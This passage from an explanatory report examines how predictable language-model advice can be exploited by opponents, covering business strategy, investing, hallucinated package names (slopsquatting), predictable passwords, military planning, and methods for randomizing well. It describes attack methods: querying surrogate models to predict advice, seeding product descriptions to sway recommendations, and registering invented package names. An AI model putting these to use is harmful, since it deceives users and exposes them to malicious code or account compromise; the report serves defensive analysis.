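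Private facts can be harder to guess than wording. Suppose a surrogate would predict the advice with probability $q$ if it had all the facts, but on a fraction $r$ of nights the guard's chatbot knows something that reverses its recommendation. If the burglar never learns when this happens, his expected gain falls from $2q-1$ to

$$(1-2r)(2q-1).$$

With $q=0.97$ and a reversal on one night in five, his gain drops from 0.94 to 0.56. He can do better if he knows what kinds of facts to look for, since he can ask the surrogate what it would recommend if a camera were broken and then check the camera. Seeing other text that the advisor has written may also help him. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj and Kaya, 2026) found that private information in a model's prompt can leave statistical traces in its answers to unrelated requests.

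The effect of extra training probably depends on its purpose. The two Llama models suggest that a company can add a new skill to a model without changing most of its answers. But Dierking and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, show that training aimed at a particular choice can quickly reverse what a model recommends. A burglar who practised on the original model would then often prepare for the wrong door. None of these studies measured how well an original model's answers predict those of a version trained on a company's own decisions.

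Finally, the guard can ignore the advice. If she tosses a fair coin instead on a randomly chosen fraction $d$ of nights, the burglar's gain shrinks by the same fraction. In the example with private facts, ignoring the advice one night in three would reduce his gain from 0.56 to 0.38. But people who choose for themselves instead of tossing a coin tend to switch too often, as the tennis players did, so a burglar who has watched her for long enough may predict some of those nights as well.

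## Is there evidence of predictable advice being exploited in practice?

There seem to be few, if any, published cases of someone profiting by predicting a language model's advice. Researchers have found that models give uniform advice in several fields where users have opponents, but they have seldom checked whether an opponent can predict it. The evidence is strongest in software, where outsiders have found invented names and passwords that models keep repeating.

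| Field | Is the advice alike? | Has an outsider predicted it? | Has anyone profited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business strategy | Yes, in simulated choices | Not tested | No known case |
| Investing | Probably, judging by trades | Not tested | Only in simulations |
| Software | Yes, for some invented names and passwords | Yes | A harmless test showed how |
| Military planning | Varied in text, unclear in action | Not tested | No known case |

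### Business strategy

In March 2026 Romasanta, Thomas and Levina published a study of how language models choose between business strategies. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). The models had to pick one of two answers to a common workplace question, such as whether a company should prioritize long-term or short-term growth, or whether it should use technology to automate workers' tasks or to help workers do them.

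The models usually favored the same side, which suggests that their advice did not depend much on each company's situation. They often kept the same preference when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for an analysis of pros and cons. ChatGPT sometimes avoided the choice by recommending both options. Levina, one of the researchers, writes in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* that the models picked the same fashionable strategies almost uniformly, regardless of context. The researchers think the models absorbed these preferences from their training text, where words like "augmentation" have good associations and words like "commoditization" have bad ones.

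This kind of uniformity is especially useful to an opponent. If a recommendation hardly depends on a company's circumstances, a rival can guess it without knowing them. The burglar, by contrast, may get a wrong prediction from his surrogate model if he doesn't know about the broken camera.

The study did not test how rivals would respond, however, and for many of its questions they might have no useful response. A company that decides to help its workers with technology may be no worse off if a competitor finds out. Product choices are more likely to be exploitable. In Yang and Zhang's business game, the startup can guarantee an average of \$6 million by mixing. Suppose its chatbot instead always recommends the affordable product, which earns \$15 million unless the competitor matches it, and the competitor guesses this with probability $q$. The startup then expects

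$$15(1-q)$$

million dollars, which is less than 6 only if $q$ is above 60 percent. If the chatbot always recommends luxury, which earns at most \$10 million, the threshold is 40 percent. Nobody seems to have measured how often real competitors guess right, or how often managers follow such advice in the first place.

Sellers can also exploit an advisor by changing what it reads. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested three models on product recommendations in which a well-known brand competed against a fictional one with identical specifications. Marketing language was added to the fictional brand's description, while the known brand's description stayed neutral.

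Claims that resembled evidence, such as clinical trials or customer testimonials, ended the known brand's dominance of the recommendations 50 to 73 percent of the time. Sales pressure, such as warnings that stock was running out, did so only about 10 to 13 percent of the time. How strongly a claim should be worded to have the most effect also depended on the model. With one model, claims of authority succeeded 14 percent of the time when subtle, 55 percent when moderate and 9 percent when aggressive. A seller who could practise on the same model would therefore have an advantage over one who had to guess.

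The products in this experiment were the same, so shoppers would have lost nothing by switching. A seller with a worse product could try the same wording, but the experiment does not show how often that would work.

### Financial markets

Financial regulators worry that investors who use the same models will trade the same way. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) lists reports by the Bank of England, the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the International Organization of Securities Commissions that identify concentration and correlated behavior as risks. According to the website Future Nexus, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI agents could worsen market swings by responding similarly to similar prompts. She also raised the possibility of "kill switches" to halt trading across a market.

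The harm these warnings describe can occur without an opponent. If thousands of people sell the same share at once, the price can fall sharply even though nobody predicted it. Exploitation requires someone who knows in advance what those people will do. Suppose a bad headline leads a chatbot to tell many investors to sell, and their orders push a share from \$50 to \$49 before it recovers. A trader who asked the chatbot about the headline first could sell at \$50 and buy back at \$49, at the expense of the investors who sold on the way down.

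The best field evidence that chatbots make investors trade more alike comes from ChatGPT outages. Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) studied 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compared trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading in the same stocks at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

Trading volume among retail (individual) investors fell by 5.6 percent when ChatGPT was down, which suggests that some of them were using it to trade. Share prices also moved together less during outages. A single common factor normally explained 17.0 percent of the variation in five-minute returns across the market, but 11.4 percent during outages. The part of price volatility common to the whole market fell by 27.5 percent.

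This is good evidence that ChatGPT affected trading, but weaker evidence that it gave investors the same advice. The study had no data on prompts, answers or individual accounts, and it measured disagreement among investors indirectly, partly through unusual trading volume. Professional investors also lost access to ChatGPT during the outages, and some of the changes may have come from people trading less rather than differently. The most direct measure of one-sided trading, the gap between retail buying and selling, did not change significantly in size during outages, though it fluctuated more.

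Xiaoxue He also found a pattern that a trader might be able to use. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to fall further in the 15 minutes after heavy retail selling and rebound over the next three to five days, as would be expected if investors were overreacting together. But the difference between outages and ordinary times was only weakly significant, and the study did not look for traders who had profited from the pattern.

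*AIDA* (2026) combines the outage histories of AI providers with cryptocurrency transaction records from the Ethereum, Base and Solana blockchains. These data can show whether trading changes when a model is unavailable, but they do not include the advice traders received.

Similar advice can also be good for the people who take it. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied a US wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Investors who adopted it moved 7.6 percentage points more of their investment into index funds, relative to individual stocks. Index funds hold many companies, so this made their portfolios less dependent on a few of them. Baldinger estimates that the return they gave up through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified. It was easy to predict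 that a chatbot would recommend index funds, but an opponent could have gained little from this prediction against a person who buys them gradually and holds them for years.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that AI may reduce one kind of herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments in which each investor has some private information and can see what others have done. People often ignore their own information and follow the crowd. AI agents did so less, although the researchers could induce them to herd when that was the best strategy.

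This does not rule out correlated trading, because two copies of a model can reach the same decision without either copying the other. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows this in simulated markets with 15 trading agents. In one scenario, a company announced that it would issue new shares. After the announcement, the agents only bought when they all used a Mistral model and only sold when they all used a Qwen model. In markets with five agents each from Mistral, Qwen and Llama, trading was completely one-sided in 4 of 30 runs.

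A mixed population gave less protection than these figures suggest, because the wording of the news changed which models traded. In another scenario, a company announced layoffs. Adding an explanation led Mistral agents to trade on 75 percent of opportunities, up from 14 percent, while the other two families traded somewhat less. Across 30 runs, the agents went from 54 net sell orders to 55 net buy orders. Companies write their own announcements, so in principle they could test the wording on the models that investors use.

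The experiment does not show that a company could raise its share price this way. The researchers supplied so many standing orders that prices barely moved, and the models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters. In a larger follow-up with six new events, adding one favorable and one unfavorable comment to the same facts again changed which models traded, and it reduced net buying in every event. But in three of the events, rewording the comments changed which model families gained, so a company might need to test each announcement separately.

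The most direct example of profit comes from another simulation, described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders. A program learned to trade while controlling what a language model posted on a simulated social network. Another trader bought and sold according to the mood of the posts. The program learned to manipulate that trader and raised its profit by about 50 percent. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes a related risk, in which informed AI speculators coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

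These simulations show that manipulating a predictable trader can be profitable, but not that it happens in real markets, where the manipulator would have to find enough such traders and move before competitors did. The studies that *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reviews had not even applied standard measures of herding to AI agents trading in live markets.

### Invented package names and passwords

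Programmers often build software from packages, which are code that other people publish in public registries. When a language model writes code, its output sometimes includes an instruction to install a package that doesn't exist. Anyone can usually register an unused name, so an attacker who knows which nonexistent names a model generates can publish harmful code under one of them and wait for programmers to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

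In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models.

An attacker benefits only if the model gives other people the same invented name. To test whether it does, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. The model repeated 43 percent of the names all ten times and never repeated 39 percent of them. An attacker could therefore separate the stable names from the accidental ones with a few queries, without seeing anyone else's conversation. This is a simple form of the surrogate model problem.

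In a test reported in 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado found that models often recommended a nonexistent software package called "huggingface-cli", so he registered the name and uploaded an empty package. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Lanyado also found the instruction to install it in a public project belonging to the technology company Alibaba. He had predicted the advice and people had acted on it, but his package did no harm, so this is not a case of criminal exploitation.

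Randomizing would be a poor defense here. If the model invented a different name each time, the attacker would find it harder to choose one to register, but the programmer's code still wouldn't work. Stopping the model from inventing names is better. Spracklen and colleagues tried giving models information about real packages, having them check their own answers, and training them further on valid package names. The further training reduced the errors most, but it also made the code worse.

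Programmers can also check that a package exists before they install it, but this stops working once an attacker has registered the name. A company can protect itself better by installing only packages from an approved list, or by reviewing newly published ones before using them.

Passwords are different because their whole purpose is to be hard to guess. The security company Irregular tested several models in *Vibe Password Generation* (2026). It asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different ones, one of which appeared 18 times. If other users got that password at the same rate, an attacker would get into 36 percent of their accounts with one guess per account.

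An attacker with access to the model that generated the passwords can start by trying the ones the model generates most often. A program that estimates strength from length and character types would still have approved these passwords, which mixed letters, numbers and symbols, because its estimate is based on an attacker having to search through all similar combinations.

Irregular's experiment shows that an outsider can predict some passwords chosen by language models, but not that anyone has broken into an account this way. People can easily avoid the problem by using a password manager, which generates passwords with a proper source of random numbers. The risk is greater when a coding agent sets up a database and writes a password into its configuration, because the person using the agent may not realize that a language model chose it.

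### Military planning

An army whose plans are easy to predict gives its enemy time to prepare. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, 2025) lists "eluding predictable results" among the remaining weaknesses in using AI for planning. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates possible courses of action for commanders. He accepts that such systems can speed up planning but argues that they should not replace human judgment.

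Part of his argument comes from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who emphasized that each side reacts to the other. A plan that worked in past battles may fail against an enemy who expects it, and studying those battles cannot reveal when an enemy will do something unusual. This is a reason to worry about predictable AI advice, but it does not measure how predictable that advice is.

One experiment seems to point the other way. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked them to recommend a course of action to the US president in their own words. Each model answered 20 times per simulation, and the researchers compared every pair of answers.

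Their inconsistency score uses BERTScore, a measure of similarity that a language model calculates by matching words according to their meaning in context. If $B(a_i,a_j)$ is the similarity of two answers, the score is the average difference over all 190 pairs:

$$\frac{1}{190}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-B(a_i,a_j)\big).$$

Identical texts score 0, and unrelated ones score about 1. To interpret scores in between, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the wording gave 0.37. They treated scores above 0.25 as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

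All five models exceeded that threshold. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. When the researchers read pairs of answers, they found recommendations that had little or nothing in common. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice even at a temperature of zero, and for most models it could have a larger effect than random sampling.

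This does not settle whether an enemy could predict the advice, because the score compares whole texts and an enemy may care about only one part. Twenty plans could differ in diplomatic messages, timing and number of ships, yet all send the fleet to the same place. If the plans send it to different places, some of those may be bad choices.

Suppose a convoy of 30 trucks can take a northern road, a southern road or a track through a marsh. The enemy can ambush one of the two roads, and the convoy will lose 10 trucks if it takes that road. If it takes the marsh track, it will lose 24 trucks whatever the enemy does. The table shows the average loss against an enemy who knows how likely the advisor is to recommend each route.

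| Advice | Trucks lost |
|---|---|
| Always north, worded differently each time | 10.0 |
| North or south, with equal odds | 5.0 |
| North, south or marsh, with equal odds | 11.3 |

All three advisors could get a high inconsistency score, but only the second varies between actions that are both worth taking, with the right probabilities. The first advisor's plans might score as inconsistent because their text varies, but the enemy would always know where to wait. The third advisor is hard to predict, but its advice is the worst of the three because it sometimes recommends a plan that nobody should choose.

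The wargame results are also more than two years old, and the models did not write out long reasoning before answering. The newer models in Foster's study became much less varied when they reasoned at length first, although his matching pennies game was far simpler than a military crisis. To find out whether current models give exploitable military advice, researchers would have to sort the models' recommendations by action and let an opposing player prepare for the most common action.

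There seems to be no public case of an enemy predicting a plan that an AI system helped to make. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an army that could predict its enemy's plans would have good reason to keep that secret. So would a trader who found a profitable pattern in the advice other investors receive.

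## How can an advisor be made to randomize well?

An advisor that sends the guard to site A every night may have calculated the wrong odds, or it may have correctly calculated that she should cover A three nights in four and still answer "A" every time. A source of random numbers can fix the second failure but not the first. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably fix either, because it makes the options closer to equally likely, regardless of the odds the game requires.

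An opponent can exploit a model that is told the right odds but doesn't follow them. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect. The prompt told them to make each server equally likely so that an adaptive attacker couldn't exploit the choice. If the models did this, an attacker would succeed 75 percent of the time. An attacker who targeted the server that a model inspected least often in 1,024 separate requests would succeed between 96.6 and 99.9 percent of the time.

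### Giving the model random numbers

Foster gave his six models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models could request up to four numbers per decision and choose whether and how to use them.

When the prompt stated the odds, every model used the tool in more than 99 percent of its decisions. The models nearly always followed a simple rule, such as choosing a letter with a 25 percent chance when the number was below 0.25. The table shows their average errors in percentage points. Even perfect randomizing would show some error, because Foster collected only 120 choices at each probability from the commercial models and 480 from the others.

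| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

This almost completely fixes implementation. In matching pennies, where the models had to find the odds themselves, the tool helped less. The next table shows how often each model requested a number when Row had a large prize ($k=4$ or $k=8$). It also shows how much an opponent could gain over the equilibrium payoff, averaged over all versions of the game. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

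| Model | Used the tool | Opponent's gain without it | Opponent's gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% (4.0 to 9.2) |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% (10.1 to 17.3) |

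At $k=2$, where neither action has an advantage, all six models used the tool at least 96 percent of the time. Some of them seem to have treated randomizing as a way to break ties and stopped when one action looked better. Playing as Row at $k=8$, Gemma requested a number in only 21 of 1,440 decisions and chose Top in 99 percent of them.

Nemotron had a different problem. It usually drew a number but applied the wrong odds. As Column at $k=8$, it chose Left 31 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent. At that overall rate, an opponent who always played Top would earn about $3.1u$ instead of $1.875u$. Nemotron's principal would also gain, averaging about $1.7u$ instead of $1.5u$, because Column benefits when Row keeps playing Top. Gemma's play as Row still hurts its principal, because it is almost the same as always playing Top.

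The gains against Haiku and Luna might be zero, but Foster's samples were small, and his data are also compatible with a fully informed opponent gaining as much as 14 percent against Haiku and 18.5 percent against Luna. He recommends that principals who know the right odds give the model both the odds and the tool.

Shuffling the prompt is another way to bring in outside randomness. As Row at $k=2$, Gemma always chose the first-listed action, so software that secretly listed the actions in random order would have made it equally likely to choose each one. In simulated surveys, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the wording of the question, which reduced GPT-4o's error by 21 percent. But shuffling cannot produce uneven odds on purpose, and it does nothing when a model prefers the same action in any order.

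### Making randomness inside the model

Some systems have no such tool. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, proposed a prompt that tells the model to write a random-looking string and then use it to choose. For the guard, this could work as follows:

1. The model writes a string, such as "k7Q".
2. It replaces each character with the number that computers use to represent it (107, 55 and 81) and adds the numbers to get 243.
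3. It divides the sum by 4 and keeps the remainder, which is 3.
4. It recommends site A if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2, and site B if it is 3.

Here the model recommends B. If the string had been "k7R", the sum would have been 244, the remainder 0 and the recommendation A.

The prompt does not specify the arithmetic. Misaki and Akiba found that DeepSeek-R1 usually chose either this sum or a similar calculation that also depends on each character's position. It often used the second for uneven odds.

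The randomness still comes from the software that draws each token. Normally, one word decides the action, and the model may give that word a probability close to 1. A long string takes many draws, and their biases can largely cancel out. Suppose the guard needs even odds, so the model divides by 2, and each character has a 90 percent chance of having an even number. If the characters are independent, the chance that the sum of $n$ characters is even is

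$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}(0.8)^n.$$

This is 90 percent for one character but only 50.2 percent for 24.

Misaki and Akiba proved a general version of this result, which assumes that the characters are independent and that most are not too biased. A second theorem lets each character depend on the earlier ones, as long as none ever becomes impossible or certain. For this, the model would have to pick a more complicated calculation at random from a suitable family. The assumptions held approximately in 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1, but the checks covered only characters close to one another. The theorems also assume that the model does its arithmetic correctly.

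The method worked well when the odds were stated. The table shows the average error over ten sets of 100 choices, measured as the percentage points of probability that would have to move to match those odds. The ordinary prompt also told the models to think before answering.

| Model | 30/70 choice, ordinary prompt | 30/70 choice, with string | Nine uneven options, ordinary prompt | Nine uneven options, with string |
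|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7 | 6.2 | 63.8 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 30.0 | 10.8 | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| o4-mini | 28.0 | 13.1 | 23.0 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6 | 4.5 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2 | 4.3 | 45.8 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary random-number program | 4.0 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

The two models known for long reasoning, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, came close to the random-number program. A longer string was not always better. On the nine-option task, DeepSeek-R1's error was 45 points with 8 characters, 14 with about 24, and 26 when the prompt asked for 128. Misaki and Akiba attribute the later rise to arithmetic mistakes. Small models struggled with the method, which made the smallest Qwen3 model they tested much worse at flipping a fair coin.

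A similar test by Jang and colleagues failed because GPT-4o based its choice on the size of a number it had made up, and those numbers varied too little. A remainder computed from the string is less sensitive to this lack of variation because changing any character can change the remainder.

Misaki and Akiba also tested the method in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to find patterns in an opponent's play. Each match lasted 100 rounds. The programs had access to every past move by both players, but the model did not. With the string, the model won about as often as it lost. It did worse when the prompt only told it to play equilibrium strategies and avoid being exploited, and it lost consistently when the prompt let it choose freely.

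### Could an opponent predict the string?

The rock-paper-scissors programs looked for patterns in past moves, but none of them ran the model they were playing against. A burglar who has the guard's model and prompt can run the model himself and generate thousands of strings. If the guard's software makes an independent random draw for each token, he can use his strings to estimate the odds of each recommendation, but not to predict which string the guard will get tonight. Knowing the odds doesn't help him if those odds are right.

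An opponent can still exploit any bias that remains. When Misaki and Akiba examined 1,000 strings that QwQ-32B wrote to flip a fair coin, 947 began with "7". This usually did not matter, because the model used the rest of the string too. But in 50 replies it used only the first character. That character was "7" in 45 of them, and the model chose tails in 43 of those 45. If the other 955 replies were fair, the model would choose tails about 52 percent of the time. In matching pennies, an opponent who knew this would gain about 0.04 pennies a round, compared with a full penny against a model that always chose tails.

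The danger is greater if the draws are not fresh. With greedy decoding and repeatable software, the burglar could reproduce the guard's string exactly. The string might still look random, since Misaki and Akiba found that a model could write complex sequences of strings at temperature zero, especially after long reasoning.

A model may also write a string and then ignore it. Misaki and Akiba warn that reasoning models can make up the calculation unless the prompt requires them to write it out.

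In 2025, Misaki and Akiba had a practical reason to keep the randomness inside the model, since DeepSeek-R1 often got the names or inputs of their random-number tools wrong. The newer models Foster tested rarely had this problem. Gu and colleagues found that leading models can turn externally supplied random numbers into choices with the required odds, although they may fail when the conversion is complicated. A guard whose software can supply random numbers therefore has little reason to rely on a string the model generates.

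### Describing the odds before drawing

A model can also list probabilities for its options and have another program make the random choice. This is the idea behind verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for repetitive answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the model writes five jokes with probabilities of 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 percent, and ordinary code then picks one according to those probabilities.

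The method depends on whether the model states accurate probabilities. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was accurate when the prompt gave the odds. But in *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a much smaller 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found its written probabilities as inaccurate as its choices. On types of distribution reserved for testing, verbalized sampling reduced the model's typical error, minus the error expected by chance, only from 0.59 to 0.52.

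Asking for probabilities may add little if the goal is just a varied list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o scored 92.8 percent for coverage with the simple request and 87.2 percent with verbalized sampling.

The wording of the guard's request matters. If she asks for possible recommendations and their probabilities, the model may report how suitable it finds each one. A reply of 90 percent for A and 10 percent for B would be a reasonable ranking, but if she followed it she would lose 0.90 a night instead of 0.75. She should ask for the odds that would leave the burglar nothing to exploit. Foster's transcripts show that many models can calculate these odds. But there seems to be no published test in which a model states equilibrium odds,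 a program makes the draw, and an opponent who can query the model tries to win.

### Training the model to vary its answers

Training can change the model's own probabilities so that it doesn't need a tool or a special prompt to randomize. Some methods reward variety. According to Misaki and Akiba, diverse preference optimization (DivPO) trains a model to favor rare but good responses, and DARLING adds a learned measure of diversity to the reward in reinforcement learning.

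This may help people who want varied stories or ideas, but variety alone does not give a principal the right odds. If a chatbot went from always recommending A to recommending each site half the time, its advice would be more diverse, but the guard's expected loss would rise from 1 to 1.5.

Arabi and colleagues developed a method that trains a model to follow stated odds. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each answer, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. How well the answers match the odds can only be measured across the whole group, but if every answer gets that same group score, none is above average and the model learns nothing.

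Arabi and colleagues instead give each answer the score

$$2\big(q(x)-\hat p(x)\big),$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability that answer $x$ should have and $\hat p(x)$ is its share of the other answers in the group. Suppose the guard's chatbot should recommend A 75 percent of the time, but 60 answers in a group of 64 recommend A. Each answer recommending A gets about −0.37 and each one recommending B gets about 0.40, so training makes B more likely. Arabi and colleagues proved that, on average, such training moves the model toward the stated odds, apart from a small error that shrinks as the group gets larger.

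After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, the small Qwen model followed requested odds much more closely. When the prompt asked for a 0.5 percent chance of heads, the model gave heads a 68 percent chance before training and about 4 percent afterwards. That is still eight times too high, which could matter to someone who wanted to take an expensive action only rarely. On types of distribution it had not seen in training, its typical error fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

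Supervised training on the same odds reduced the error nearly as much, to 0.41, but it damaged the model's other abilities. The model's score fell by 10 points on a general knowledge test and by 23 on an instruction-following test. With the new method, neither score changed by more than chance would explain. In a separate experiment with opinion surveys and drawing balls from an urn, the knowledge score fell by 2 points.

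The method may have trouble with a model that has already collapsed. If all 64 answers in a group recommend A, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing about B from that group. When B has a 1 percent chance, about half of the groups of 64 will contain no B. Jang and colleagues measured some gaps in GPT-4o so large that B would hardly ever appear.

Decoding settings can undo even successful training. Arabi and colleagues measured their results at a temperature of 1, and a different temperature would shift uneven odds. Someone must also give the model the right odds, or a prompt from which it can infer them. No researcher seems to have tested DivPO, DARLING or this newer method against an opponent who tries to predict the model's choices.

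### From payoffs to an action

A principal can avoid most of these problems by using the language model for only part of the decision:

1. List the actions available to each side.
2. Estimate what each combination of actions would be worth to each side.
3. Use an ordinary program to calculate the best odds.
4. Draw a random number outside the model and look up the action.
5. Carry out that action.

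The model can help with the first two steps, which require knowledge of the situation. The third is a standard calculation that also excludes actions never worth taking. In the convoy example, it would give each road a 50 percent chance and the marsh track none. In the fourth step, the guard covers A if the number is below 0.75 and B otherwise.

The last step is harder than it sounds, because people may be tempted to draw again when they dislike the result. Suppose the guard draws again whenever the first draw sends her to B, the less valuable site, and then accepts the second result. She will cover B on only one night in 16. A burglar who learns this will go to B, and the guard's expected loss will rise from 0.75 to 0.94.

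An opponent may also exploit mistakes in the first step. If the chatbot leaves a skylight off its list of ways into the building, the program will give the skylight no protection, however well it randomizes over the listed entrances. A burglar may discover the omission by asking a surrogate model for the same list.

### When the payoffs are wrong

The guard will choose the wrong odds if she misjudges what the goods are worth. Suppose she knows that the goods at B are worth 1 but misjudges those at A, which are worth 3. If she thinks the goods at A are worth $v$, she will cover A with probability $v/(v+1)$. The table shows what happens if the burglar knows both her odds and the true values.

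| Guard's estimate for A | How often she covers A | Burglar's best target | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | 1.50 |
| 2 | 67% | A | 1.00 |
| 3 (correct) | 75% | either | 0.75 |
| 4 | 80% | B | 0.80 |
| 6 | 86% | B | 0.86 |
| 9 | 90% | B | 0.90 |

Guessing A's value too low is much worse than guessing it too high. If the guard thinks A is worth less than 2, she would do better to stand at A every night than to randomize at her chosen odds. Overestimating A's value never raises her expected loss above 1.

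This matters when she is unsure how much A is worth. Suppose A is equally likely to be worth 2 or 4, and the burglar knows which. If she uses the average of 3 and covers A 75 percent of the time, she will lose 0.875 on average. Covering it 80 percent of the time, as though it were worth 4, reduces her average loss to 0.80. A program can make this calculation if she gives it the possible values and their probabilities instead of a single estimate.

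### Randomized patrols at Los Angeles airport

Airport police in Los Angeles have used this kind of procedure since August 2007. The program, called ARMOR, chose where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and when to send dog patrols to its eight terminals (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010, *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*).

The police had previously rotated the checkpoints and made some random changes by hand, but their schedules still had a clear pattern because they never used the same checkpoint two days in a row. Walker and Wooders found the same excessive switching in tennis serves.

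For each target, security experts supplied four payoffs: what an attack would be worth to the police and to the attacker, with and without protection. In an illustration from the paper, an attacker gains 30 if the target is unprotected and loses 10 if it is protected. If the police protect it with probability $c$, he expects

$$30(1-c)-10c=30-40c,$$

so he does better to stay away if $c$ is above 75 percent. The police could not ask attackers for their payoffs, so the experts estimated them from intelligence. ARMOR also allowed for different kinds of attackers, such as a well-funded group and an amateur, each with its own payoffs and probability.

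ARMOR modeled the police as a leader who commits to probabilities that an attacker can learn by watching. It calculated the best probabilities, used them to draw a random schedule, and displayed the schedule in a spreadsheet. Officers could require or forbid a checkpoint at a particular time, and the program warned them if their changes forced it to schedule a very unlikely checkpoint. Jain and colleagues report that officers chose not to change the schedules. The officers had objected to an early version that planned the dog patrols in great detail, and preferred one that left them some freedom to respond to events.

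By January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. Officers found 30 drug-related offenses at checkpoints in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. But the number of checkpoints had also changed, and Jain and colleagues caution against reading much into the comparison. Catching people with drugs also doesn't directly test whether the schedule would stop a terrorist who had studied it.

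In a simulation using the airport's own payoffs for dog patrols, the police averaged a payoff of 1.11 with three dogs and ARMOR's odds, compared with −1.47 with six dogs and even odds. In another simulation, an attacker watched the checkpoints for up to 100 days and used simple methods to find patterns. ARMOR's schedules did better than both a fixed rotation and random schedules that never repeated a checkpoint on consecutive days. These comparisons assume that the experts' payoffs are right and that attackers choose the best target, so they show that ARMOR's odds suit the model of the airport but don't measure how much safer the airport became.

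When a problem is larger, estimating the payoffs can become the hardest part. Jain and colleagues built a similar program, IRIS, for the US Federal Air Marshal Service, which places armed officers on flights. In a test with 2,571 flights, entering four payoffs for each would have required 10,284 numbers. IRIS instead calculated the payoffs from flight characteristics that affect risk, which reduced the number of entries to 114. It could then find the odds for thousands of flights in less than 15 minutes.

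## Does deliberately random advice conflict with transparency and oversight?

Suppose the guard's software randomly picks site B one night, she goes there, and the burglar takes the goods from site A. The next morning, the owner of site A asks how the software makes its choices, why it sent her to B, whether she can prove that it did, and why nobody overruled it. These questions reflect four demands people make of automated advice: disclose the method, give reasons for each decision, be able to reproduce it later, and let a person intervene. Random advice can meet the demands for disclosure and reproduction quite well. It is harder to give a satisfying reason for a single random choice, and people who overrule the software can distort the probabilities with which the guard visits each site.

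### Disclosing the method

The guard can safely publish the right odds if each draw stays secret until the burglar has chosen a site. She could also publish the model, the prompt and the program that turns the odds into an action, which a guard with a deterministic advisor can't do safely.

Publishing the payoffs behind the odds is riskier. If the goods at A are worth $a$ and those at B are worth $b$, the guard should cover A with probability $a/(a+b)$. From odds of 75 to 25, the burglar can infer that A is worth three times as much as B, but he needs the payoffs to learn whether the goods are worth a few dollars or a few million. Knowing the amounts doesn't help him choose between the sites, since he expects the same gain from each, but it may help him decide whether to attempt a burglary at all.

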